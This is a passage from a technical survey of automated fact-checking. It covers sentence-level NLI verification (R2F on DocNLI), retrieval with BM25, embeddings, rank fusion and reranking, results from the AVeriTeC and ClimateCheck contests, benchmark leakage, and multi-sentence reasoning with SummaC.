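The other rule uses 11 bell-shaped functions, called Gaussian kernels, centred on values $\mu_j$ between 0 and 1:

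$$V_i^j = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{y}_i - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right), \qquad V_{HP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} V_i$$

Each kernel responds to sentence scores near its centre, and averaging these responses over all sentences gives something like a smoothed histogram of the scores. Another small network computes the document score from this histogram. In the hurricane example, the histogram would have four sentences near the high end of the score range and one near the low end.

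Taking the minimum score worked best on both the development and the test data, while the kernel rule labelled almost every text "not entailment". Wang and colleagues conclude that averaging does not suit the task, but their kernel settings may also explain the result. The kernels have a width of 0.01. If their centres are evenly spaced, they are 0.1 apart, so a score of 0.95 would be five widths from the nearest centre and would have almost no effect. The test is therefore weak evidence against averaging in general.

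*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) provides better evidence. It measures how much the probability a language model assigns to an answer drops when the source text is removed. A small drop suggests that the answer doesn't depend on the source. Measuring the drop for each sentence, instead of averaging it over the whole answer, raised AUC by 0.033 to 0.071 across the three benchmarks. AUC here is the probability that a random unsupported sentence is scored as more suspicious than a random supported one.

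Taking the minimum sentence score also makes errors more likely as a claim gets longer, just as taking the highest passage score does as the premise gets longer. If the NLI model wrongly rejected 5% of accurate sentences, and these errors were independent, the checker would reject 23% of accurate five-sentence texts and 40% of accurate ten-sentence texts.

### Results on DocNLI

Wang and colleagues compared R2F with three simpler models. Two, based on RoBERTa and Longformer, join premise and claim into one input and cut off what doesn't fit. The third, semantic matching, encodes each document separately and compares the results. The table gives test-set scores in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

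| Model | Macro F1 | Supported texts accepted | Unsupported texts caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, joined input | 63.26 | 80.32 | 73.11 | 76.7 |
| Semantic matching | 65.04 | 85.49 | 73.80 | 79.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, joined input | 71.96 | 91.57 | 80.33 | 86.0 |
| R2F with RoBERTa-base | 74.22 | 87.04 | 84.01 | 85.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, joined input | 75.66 | 94.74 | 83.40 | 89.1 |
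| R2F with RoBERTa-large | 78.48 | 88.07 | 87.82 | 87.9 |

The two models that can process more of the document did worst. Semantic matching uses the full text, but it reduces each document to a summary vector before comparing them, which can easily lose a detail such as a single wrong date. Wang and colleagues suspect that Longformer's simplified way of comparing words, which lets it handle long inputs, also misses fine details.

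R2F has the best macro F1, 2.8 points above the joined-input model with the same large encoder, but the joined-input model has higher balanced accuracy. (The joined-input model's macro F1 of 75.66 is from the researchers' own rerun. The score in the original work corresponds to 75.98.) R2F caught about 10,300 more unsupported texts than the joined-input model and wrongly rejected about 2,200 more supported ones. This is a good trade-off on a test set in which 88% of the texts are unsupported, and it raises macro F1, but it could be a bad one where most texts are accurate.

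Some of R2F's advantage may therefore come from being stricter, as one would expect from a rule that takes the minimum. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5 throughout and did not report whether a higher threshold would have helped the joined-input model as much. Even so, only about half of the texts that R2F accepted were entailed, and its overall accuracy of 87.86% is barely above the 87.6% a program would get by always answering "not entailment".

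The gain also depends on the number of evidence sentences. With RoBERTa-base, macro F1 was 72.65 with three sentences, 71.30 with four, 74.22 with five, 73.39 with six and 72.31 with seven, against 71.96 for the joined-input model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between missing evidence and adding noise. That would explain a peak at five, but it doesn't obviously explain why four sentences did worse than three. They used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and a lead of two or three points deserves some caution.

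Both R2F and the joined-input model still scored more than 10 points lower on the longer samples than on the shorter ones. R2F's lead over the other model was larger on the longer samples. On the development data, R2F did slightly worse than the joined-input model on samples of up to 150 words. These samples fit into RoBERTa whole, leaving little for retrieval to improve.

A later comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from splitting the claim. In *Cross-Document Cross-Lingual NLI via RST-Enhanced Graph Fusion and Interpretability Prediction*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran both designs on DocNLI, and R2F was again about two points ahead (a weighted F1 of 89.16 against 87.09). They also tested both on a new dataset where each premise is a pair of news documents in different languages and each claim is a single sentence, so there is nothing to fuse. R2F was one point ahead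 on the original texts, with a macro F1 of 65.42, and 1.6 points behind on an English translation. Both designs beat GPT-4o, which scored 54.00 on the original texts, but they were trained on this dataset and GPT-4o saw only a few examples.

### One hundred long texts, sentence by sentence

A document-level score doesn't measure whether the system rejected the right sentence or found the right evidence. To test this, Wang and colleagues annotated 100 test samples by hand, all longer than 800 words, with more than 350 claim sentences in total. For each claim sentence they recorded a label and one or more evidence groups. The claim that Tony Abbott would withdraw Australia's ambassador to Indonesia, for example, has two groups because two sentences in the article each establish it. About 17% of the claim sentences had more than one group.

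In the annotation, 84 of the 100 texts were "not entailment", but about 57% of the individual sentences were entailed. Most unsupported texts, like the hurricane report, contained both accurate and inaccurate sentences, which a document label doesn't show.

The table compares search methods on these texts. The figures are percentages of claim sentences, except for precision, which is the share of retrieved sentences that belonged to the evidence. "Both right" means the system found a complete evidence group and gave the correct label.

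| Search method | Complete evidence found | Precision | Label right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 17.2 | 6.8 | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| Word overlap | 87.4 | 31.5 | 76.2 | 68.9 |
| BM25 | 87.2 | 31.5 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| Embeddings, unsupervised | 85.0 | 30.4 | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Embeddings, trained on NLI data | 85.0 | 31.3 | 73.5 | 65.0 |

Precision is low largely because R2F always returns five sentences. If only one sentence in the document counts as evidence, precision can't exceed 20%. Wang and colleagues still regard the extra text as noise that could mislead the reader. The recall figures may be somewhat inflated, because the annotators started from candidates that these same search methods had returned. They added missing evidence when they noticed it, but they could more easily overlook a passage that every method had missed.

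With word overlap, the system gave the wrong label to 23.8% of the sentences. It mislabelled 18.6% of all sentences despite having complete evidence for them, and these cases make up nearly four fifths of the errors. Reading the evidence was thus a bigger problem than retrieving it, at least when the search covered only one article.

A similar pattern appears when the reader is a modern language model. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence through their own checker and found 34 claims that it labelled "not enough information" when it should have marked them as supported or refuted. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. It gave no definite verdict in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18 it gave one that automatic consistency checks then overturned. The test made search deliberately easy by using very small evidence collections, with about 50 passages for each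 Wikipedia dataset.

### Why random evidence does so well

R2F scored a macro F1 of 74.22 on DocNLI when it used word overlap to pick the most relevant sentences, and 70.98 when Wang and colleagues gave it five random sentences instead. The joined-input model, which reads as much of the article as fits, scored 71.96. All three results use RoBERTa-base. The search step, which the whole design depends on, seems to contribute only about three points.

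The main reason is that an "entailment" verdict requires a passage that supports the claim, while "not entailment" is correct whether the premise contradicts the claim or never mentions it. A reader given irrelevant passages therefore tends to answer "not entailment", which is right for an unsupported claim even if the search failed. Wang and colleagues call this evidence dependency bias. On the hurricane report, the random search didn't find complete evidence for any of the five sentences, but the system still correctly rejected the report.

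DocNLI's many short premises also help. A 150-word text has about six sentences of average length, so five random sentences leave out very little of it.

On the annotated long texts, the system with random sentences labelled 66.9% of claim sentences correctly. Only 13.1% of all claim sentences had both a correct label and complete evidence, so about four fifths of the correct labels came without complete evidence.

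The bias can't explain all of these. Only about 43% of the annotated sentences are "not entailment", so even if the system got all of them right, at least 24 of its 67 points came from correct "entailment" verdicts. At most 13 of those 24 had complete evidence. The system must therefore have correctly accepted at least a tenth of all the sentences on incomplete evidence. It may have relied on partial matches, or on how plausible each sentence was by itself.

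The difference between the search methods is much clearer when a correct answer requires complete evidence as well as the right label. On that measure, random search scores 13.1% and word overlap 68.9%, a gap of 56 points instead of three.

Because of this bias, a "not entailment" verdict may mean only that the premise doesn't cover the subject. A third label helps only if the verifier applies it correctly. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, such as a different founding year. If the evidence never mentions the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient". According to the project's documentation, a language model without this rule confuses the two cases and labels too many claims as refuted.

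### The same steps with stronger readers

The usual way to check a long text is still to split it, search for evidence and verify each part, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The parts are often smaller than sentences, the evidence often comes from a web search, and a large language model usually reads the evidence. Many systems have also kept the two labels. The general formulation in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) labels each part "supported" or "not supported" and then combines the labels. EAVer puts all the steps into one trained model, which groups related statements, decides whether each group needs a search, and keeps short notes on the results for later statements. It averaged about three searches per text, while the fixed pipelines in the same comparison needed between 16 and 107.

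*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the system most similar to R2F. It also checks a text sentence by sentence, but it searches the web and has a language model choose among three labels. The model gives a simple sentence one verdict. For a complicated sentence, it first judges each pair of linked entities, such as a storm and its date. The sentence is refuted if any pair is refuted, and supported only if every pair is supported. This adapts R2F's minimum rule to three labels.

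When some pairs remain undecided, ElementCheck rewrites them as a new claim and searches again before giving a verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader and every sentence checked in detail, this second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%, and balanced accuracy from 55% to 70%. Doubling the number of search results without a second search did not help. On the hurricane report, a system of this kind might show that "in 1989" is wrong, not just unsupported, since a web search could return a source that dates the storm to 1992.

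Distinguishing the three labels is still harder than separating supported sentences from the rest. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck and two rival systems all covered, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy was 0.738 with two labels and 0.571 with three. The drop is partly due to the lower baseline, since guessing would score 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect checker scores 1, the results are 0.48 and 0.36.

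## Finding the evidence

R2F searches a single article that someone has already chosen. A fact-checker usually starts with only a claim, so the software has to find the relevant pages in an encyclopedia, an archive of scientific papers or the web. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the 293 claims from their deliberately easy test through the same checker again, this time against about 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for the real-world claims, large archives of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

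### Searching by words

The standard word-based method is BM25. It scores a document *d* for a query *q* (here the claim) by adding up a contribution from each word *t* of the query:

$$\text{BM25}(d,q) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_{t,d} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\overline{dl}}\right)}$$

IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few documents contain, so "Marlby" gets much more weight than "bridge", and "the" gets almost none. The fraction depends on how often the word occurs in the document ($f_{t,d}$) and on the document's length $|d|$ relative to the average length $\overline{dl}$. Common values for the constants $k_1$ and $b$ are 1.5 and 0.75.

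With those values, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes its IDF. Two occurrences contribute 1.43 times the IDF, and ten contribute 2.17 times. The contribution never exceeds 2.5 times the IDF, however often the word is repeated. A long document is more likely to contain a given word by chance, so the formula gives its matches less weight. A single occurrence in a document twice the average length contributes 0.69 times the IDF.

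BM25 needs no training, and it is fast even on millions of documents because it uses an index of which documents contain which words. It fails when the claim and the evidence use different words. Usmanova and colleagues give the example of a claim that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth and a supporting abstract that uses "suppresses". The mismatch is worse with social media posts. One post about ice caps that began with "LOL" shared no words with the right abstract, and the search returned an abstract about sea-surface temperature.

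### Searching by meaning

Dense retrieval compares embeddings instead of words. A neural network computes one for every passage in the collection (768 numbers long in the system of Pavlíček and colleagues) and one for the claim. The search then returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity to the claim:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Engineers train the network to give texts on the same subject similar embeddings, so "inhibits" and "suppresses" should end up close together. The system can compute the passages' embeddings once, in advance, and then embed only the claim at search time.

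Embeddings can overlook small details, as in the hurricane report, and can also confuse similar people, places or events. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) describes a checker that searches Wikipedia with both BM25 and embeddings, and analyses 250 of its errors. The main cause was failed retrieval, especially retrieving evidence about the wrong entity.

### Combining the rankings

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. The scores aren't directly comparable, since a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit and a cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each passage's rank *r* in each list *L*:

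$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{L} \frac{1}{60 + r_L(d)}$$

Suppose the claim is that repairs to the Marlby bridge cost £4 million, and the two searches return these passages among others:

| Passage | Rank by words | Rank by embeddings | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council accounts for the bridge repairs | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| News story about a £4 million school in Marlby | 1 | 12 | 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303 |
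| Column on "what we paid to restore the old crossing" | 30 | 1 | 1/90 + 1/61 = 0.0275 |
| History of the Marlby bridge | 2 | not returned | 1/62 = 0.0161 |

The accounts come first although neither search ranked them first. The constant 60 makes the score difference between neighbouring ranks tiny, so whether a passage appears in both lists matters much more than its exact rank. Pavlíček and colleagues keep 40 candidates from each search, so even a passage ranked 40th in both lists (0.0200) beats one ranked first in only one (0.0164). This helps when the two searches make different mistakes, but it pushes down a good paraphrase that only the embedding search can find.

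The alternative is to rescale the BM25 and embedding scores from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried eleven weightings on 166 scientific claims, each with one source abstract to search. The top five sentences included an annotated evidence sentence for 92.8% of the claims with BM25 alone, 93.4% with embeddings alone and 95.2% with equal weights. The gap between the worst and the best is four claims, so fusion makes little difference when the search covers one abstract.

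### Reranking

A reranker processes the claim and a passage together, as an NLI classifier does, and returns a relevance score. This is more accurate than comparing separate embeddings of the two, but the model must run once per passage, which is too slow for a whole collection. Systems therefore narrow the collection with a faster method first and rerank only the passages that remain.

*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval pipeline for a contest in which systems check social-media claims about the climate against about 394,000 scientific abstracts. BM25 selects 1,500 abstracts per claim. An embedding model trained on the contest's data reorders these, and a reranker then picks the final five from the top 150. The later stages cannot recover an abstract that BM25 leaves out.

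This funnel, the contest's baseline, found 40.3% of the relevant abstracts, and the best 2026 entry found 44.3%. These scores make the task look a little harder than it is. The test set has about six relevant abstracts per claim, so five results often can't include them all. The annotators also couldn't judge every abstract, so a relevant one may count as a miss.

### Choosing the query

The claim itself is often a poor search query. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a check on 20 real claims. Searching the web for the claim found complete evidence for six, searching with questions written by a language model found it for nine, and searching with questions written by human annotators found it for 16. Some systems instead have a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim and search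 with that, because it is likely to share vocabulary with real ones.

Checking a claim can also require several searches in sequence. Pavlíček and colleagues use the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives Mira's birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The third passage shares almost no words with the claim, but a search for "Alder" would find it easily.

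They tested four ways of organising such follow-up searches, including an agent that chose its own search tools. In the easy condition, these took two to nine times as many model calls as a single search and did not consistently improve accuracy. On the full collections, none recovered the lost accuracy. A further test of the agent on 714 Wikipedia claims gave the same result. The checker used a fairly small model with 9 billion parameters, so a stronger model might make better use of the extra searches.

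### AVeriTeC

Wikipedia always covers the subject of a FEVER claim. AVeriTeC, released in 2023, uses claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Its evidence consists of questions a checker would need to ask and answers from web pages.

AVeriTeC includes a claim Morgan Griffith made in November 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. Through their questions, the annotators found that emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but that carbon dioxide emissions then rose by 3.4% in 2018. The claim is labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which AVeriTeC adds to the labels supported, refuted and not enough evidence. This label covers both claims on which the sources disagree and claims that pick only the convenient facts.

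The annotation includes a test of whether the evidence is sufficient. One annotator writes the questions and answers and gives a verdict. A second annotator sees only the claim and those questions and answers, and also gives a verdict. If the verdicts differ, two more annotators repeat the process, and the organisers discard the claim if those two also disagree.

### The 2025 contest

In the first AVeriTeC contest, in 2024, most entrants relied on large commercial models. The 2025 rules allowed only models with publicly available weights, running on one graphics card with 23 GB of memory and averaging at most a minute per claim. The organisers supplied a collection of web pages for each of the 1,000 test claims. On average, each collection had 1,019 addresses, 593 of which yielded usable text, and came to about 2.5 million tokens.

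Evidence is easier to find in that collection than on the open web. The collection always includes the annotators' own sources, and the organisers built the rest partly by searching for the annotators' questions and answers, which a checker wouldn't have for a new claim.

A verdict counted only if the system also returned adequate evidence. A language model split the annotators' evidence into single facts and checked what share of them the system's evidence supported. If the share was 0.5 or less, the system got no credit for that claim.

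| Team | Model that gave the verdict | Seconds per claim | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 53.7 | 33.2% |
| HUMANE | Qwen3, 32 billion | 29.2 | 27.1% |
| Yellow Flash | Phi-4, 14 billion | 31.7 | 25.3% |
| FZIGOT | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 18.5 | 24.4% |
| EFC | Phi-4, 14 billion | 7.0 | 20.5% |
| Checkmate | Phi-4, 14 billion | 22.7 | 20.4% |
| Organisers' baseline | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33.9 | 20.2% |
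| OldJoe | Qwen3, 14 billion | 48.6 | 15.2% |

Herbert Ullrich and Jan Drchal describe the winning system in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Its search was among the simplest, relying only on embeddings and using the claim itself as the query. The system then gave the model as much retrieved text as the graphics card could hold. Teams that compressed their models to save memory and time ranked below it. Akhtar and colleagues also replaced Qwen3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which lowered the score to 26.9%, although nobody had adapted the system to GPT-4o.

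No system scored above 0.1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". These made up only 4.2% (about 42 claims) and 1.7% (about 17 claims) of the test set, so the winner's score of 0.10 on the first label amounts to about four claims. Some teams never predicted these labels, which had little effect on their overall scores because 72% of the claims were refuted.

A small human evaluation found the same weakness. Evaluators read the evidence that systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. When they judged the evidence insufficient, the system had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time.

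The evaluators also rated how well the retrieved evidence covered the annotators' evidence. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the automatic evidence score, at about 0.4. One system received a high score for evidence whose numbers contradicted the reference, apparently because the wording was similar. Small differences between teams in the table therefore don't mean much.

### Contests in 2026

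The 2026 successor uses claims that combine text with images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that HUMANE won with 54.6%, against 11.4% for the baseline. This score is not comparable with the 33.2% of 2025, because entrants in 2026 could use commercial models such as Gemini and the threshold for adequate evidence was lowered from 0.5 to 0.3.

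All the teams combined word search with embeddings to find the text evidence. Many of the supplied pages were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, so HUMANE also downloaded the pages again with a real browser, which gave it 24% more text about the claims. Scores on the two rare labels were again close to zero, except for HUMANE's 0.29 on conflicting evidence, which is about two claims out of seven.

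ClimateCheck ran again in 2026, and its best entry found 44.3% of the relevant abstracts, compared with 45.1% for the 2025 winner on the same test set. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) includes tasks on finding the scientific study that a social-media post refers to, checking claims about numbers and dates, and, for the first time, writing a complete fact-checking article.

### The same systems on four benchmarks

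Teams usually build a system for one contest and test it there. Usmanova and colleagues (August 2026) ran nine models on four datasets under the same conditions:

- **AVeriTeC:** real-world claims, checked against about 33,000 web documents.
- **SciFact:** biomedical claims written by experts, checked against about 5,000 abstracts.
- **ClimateCheck:** the social-media claims and abstracts described above.
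- **ClimateFEVER:** real-world climate claims, checked against Wikipedia.

The simplest models used no evidence. They were random guessing, two versions of a logistic regression on the words of the claim, and two small transformers trained on the claims. Llama 3.1, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, judged the claims with and without evidence retrieved by BM25. The last two were contest systems with their own search, CTU AIC's winner and SANCTUARY. Usmanova and colleagues call SANCTUARY the runner-up, but Akhtar and colleagues list its team, Yellow Flash, as third. The table gives macro F1 in per cent for a selection of these models.

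| System | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Logistic regression (TF-IDF) | no | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer, trained on the claims | no | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 70B | no | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 70B | BM25 | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| CTU AIC's system | own search | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
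| SANCTUARY | own search | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |

SANCTUARY was the best system on SciFact, with 70.0, but scored 31.4 on ClimateCheck, slightly worse than guessing. Models given no evidence did best on ClimateCheck. Retrieved evidence lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy there from 52.6% to 28.2%, and the larger Llama's from 53.9% to 34.5%. On AVeriTeC, evidence raised their accuracy by 21.6 and 6.8 points, respectively.

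The researchers blame poor search. On ClimateCheck, no system found more than 12% of the relevant abstracts in its top five results. Claims and evidence there share few words. Their average word overlap (the words that occur in both, as a share of all the words in either) is 0.047, compared with 0.122 on ClimateFEVER. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with gold evidence, which they did only for the two Llama models, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. This fits with the R2F results, where the search covered one article and most errors came from reading. When the search covers a whole collection, finding the evidence becomes a large source of error too.

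They repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on small samples:

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved with TF-IDF | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The model probably wasn't confused when accuracy dropped to 38.1%. The prompt asked for a verdict based on the evidence, so "not enough information" is the correct answer if the evidence is irrelevant, although the benchmark counts it as an error. Letting the model request a second search raised accuracy to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but lowered it to 56.4% on ClimateCheck.

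The conclusion that retrieval is the main bottleneck needs some qualification, partly because the searches in this study were weak. The funnel that Abu Ahmad and colleagues used as a baseline found 40% of ClimateCheck's relevant abstracts in its top five, though possibly on a different test split, so part of the loss comes from using general-purpose search on specialised text. Weak search also can't be the only reason the smaller Llama does worse with evidence on ClimateCheck, because a gain of about 14 points from gold evidence would lift it only to about 42%, well below its 52.6% without any evidence.

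ClimateCheck's structure may explain some of this. Its annotators labelled pairs of a claim and an abstract, so the same claim can be "supports" with one abstract and "not enough information" with another. A system that finds a different relevant abstract may reach a reasonable verdict and still be marked wrong. Usmanova and colleagues count 3,199 claims in the dataset, but Abu Ahmad and colleagues count only 958 distinct claims in the enlarged 2026 release, so many of the 3,199 are probably pairs that share a claim. However, Usmanova and colleagues also report removing duplicate claims, so it is unclear what the 3,199 counts. If pairs that share a claim ended up in both the training and the test data, a model that sees only claims could memorize the label. Usmanova and colleagues take the strong scores of such models as a sign that ClimateCheck contains shortcuts.

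Usmanova and colleagues' main caveat is that the labels may be unreliable. An earlier study found a Cohen's kappa of 0.334 between annotators for ClimateFEVER's evidence labels, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Usmanova and colleagues also had two language models sort 40 of the sampled errors into real mistakes, wrong labels and debatable cases. The models agreed with a kappa of 0.55, and each attributed 38% of the errors to wrong or debatable labels. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than about five points as noise. Most of the gaps on ClimateFEVER are that small, but SANCTUARY's best and worst results differ by 39 points.

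### Damaged evidence and other languages

Benchmarks mostly supply clean evidence in English. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested what happens when it is incomplete, altered or in another language. The November study used 190 claims each in English, German, Greek and Romanian from a European collection of fact-checks. The evidence for each claim was the fact-checkers' own article, from which a language model had removed every sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in one of four ways:

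- deleting random sentences
- deleting the sentences most similar to the claim
- changing facts in those most similar sentences
- replacing sentences with random ones in the same language

Each type of alteration had a milder version, affecting 40% of the targeted sentences, and a stronger one, affecting 70%. Factual changes lowered scores by far the most. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0% on the intact English articles, 55.8% after the milder deletion of relevant sentences, and 22.1% and 16.8% after the milder and stronger factual changes. Random replacement lowered scores the least. In German, its milder version reduced the score only from 70.5% to 66.8%.

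A verifier can score lower after factual changes to its evidence even if it reads that evidence correctly. If someone edits an article so that it no longer contradicts the claim, a verifier that relies only on its evidence should stop answering "refuted". The danger is that the verifier can't detect the edit.

The differences between languages were also large, even with intact evidence:

| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
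|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, machine-translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, machine-translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

The claims differ between languages, so some of the gap between English and Greek may come from harder claims. The translated rows use the same claims, so they are better evidence that language matters. Translation raised Llama's score by 39 points in Greek and 33 in Romanian.

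The collection has no supported claims in these languages, and Shah counted only the answer "refuted" as correct, so a program that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. The German score of 70.5% is also puzzling, because it amounts to 134 of the 190 claims, but only 109 of them had the label "refuted". The figures may be closer to the share of claims that a model called refuted than to accuracy. Both models are small and date from 2024, and much stronger ones are available now, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how a current system would perform.

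### Leakage

In a benchmark of real claims, unlike in FEVER, the answers are on the web. Suppose a fact-checking site debunks a false story a few days after it spreads, and researchers later add the story to a benchmark. A checker that searches the web finds the site's article, copies its verdict and scores a point, although the article didn't exist when the story first spread.

Retrieved pages can cause two kinds of leakage. In label leakage, the page is a fact-check of the claim. In temporal leakage, the page appeared after the claim, whether or not it mentions the claim. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, Max Glockner and colleagues found leaked evidence for most of the false claims in one dataset that used web evidence.

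The AVeriTeC contests counter temporal leakage by including only pages that were available before the claim. The 2026 contest also excluded fact-checking websites. Some leaks may remain, since a website can update a page without changing its date, and other sites can repeat a fact-check. The date limit also rules out later sources that would settle the question, such as official statistics. This is appropriate for testing how a system handles a new claim, including one that no earlier page refutes, but unnecessarily strict for checking an old one.

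Date limits don't affect what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 81.0% of the AVeriTeC sample correctly without any evidence, which suggests that it already knew many of the claims or their subjects. Akhtar and colleagues raise the same concern about the 2025 contest, because its claims date from 2024 and its most popular model was probably trained on text up to March 2025.

Testing on claims newer than a model's training data avoids the problem of memorisation. HUMANE uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training cutoff is January 2025, so Cao and colleagues split their 352 test claims at that date. HUMANE scored 73% on the newer claims and 53% on the older ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. They suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find. But only 22 claims were newer than the cutoff, so the comparison can't rule out that models remembered some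 of the older ones.

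## Reasoning across several sentences

Even if a search returns all the right passages, the verifier can fail by judging them one at a time. A document can support a claim that none of its sentences supports alone, as in the invented case of Acme's founder. Suppose the search has returned these sentences:

- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a town in France.

Together, the three sentences entail that the founder of Acme was born in France, but each one alone is neutral. The sentence about Acme doesn't give Mira's birthplace, the one about Mira's birth mentions neither Acme nor France, and the one about Alder doesn't mention Mira.

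*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) includes a short proof that some verifiers must get such claims wrong. Suppose a verifier scores a claim *m* against each piece of evidence $e_k$ separately and accepts the claim only if

$$\max_k V(m, e_k) > \tau$$

If the highest score is below the threshold $\tau$, the verifier rejects the claim even if the pieces jointly support it. A better NLI model doesn't help, because neutral is the correct label for each piece paired with the claim. The proof doesn't cover verifiers that score several pieces together.

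The sentence about Alder is also the hardest to find, because it shares little with the claim beyond the word "France". Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured the same problem on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each take two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The question names the film but not Shirley Temple, and the answer is in the paragraph about her.

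Kumar measured AUC, here the probability that a needed paragraph scores higher than an irrelevant one. On questions like this, embedding similarity had an AUC of 0.93 for needed paragraphs that don't contain the answer and 0.80 for those that do. On questions that compare two named things, both AUCs were 0.97.

The task gets harder as more passages must be combined. In MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need two to four paragraphs to answer, the AUC of embedding similarity fell from 0.82 on two-paragraph questions to 0.68 on four-paragraph questions. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar decline for a fact-checking model on claims that need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles.

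### A matrix of sentence pairs

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that checks summaries of news articles by scoring sentences in pairs. In one example, an NLI model given a whole article and a three-sentence summary assigned entailment a probability of 0.91, although the article didn't support the last sentence.

Their method splits the article and the summary into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. The entailment probabilities form a matrix with a row for each article sentence and a column for each summary sentence. The highest value in each column measures the best support for that summary sentence, and the summary's score is the mean of these maxima. In the example, the maxima were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scored 0.67. Without its last sentence, it would have scored 0.985.

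On six collections of labelled summaries, the method reached an average balanced accuracy of 72.1%. The benefit of splitting depended on the NLI model. For a model trained only on MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs, splitting both texts raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. A model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

The method fails when support is split across several sentences. In the matrix below, the premise is the three sentences about Mira, and the scores are invented. Two short texts claim that Mira founded Acme, but one says the founder was born in France and the other says Spain.

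| Premise | Mira founded Acme | The founder of Acme was born in France | The founder of Acme was born in Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme. | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mira was born in Alder. | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Alder is a town in France. | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Both texts score (0.98 + 0.06)/2 = 0.52, so the method can't distinguish the true one from the false one. Laban and colleagues also built a version that replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of scores in a column. It did better on the summaries (74.4%), but it can't solve this problem because each score still comes from a single premise sentence.

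Laban and colleagues point out that a summary sentence may fuse several article sentences. They tried pairs of neighbouring sentences instead of single sentences, but this raised balanced accuracy by less than one point in most comparisons. Either these summaries rarely fuse sentences or the fused sentences are usually not neighbours.

### WiCE

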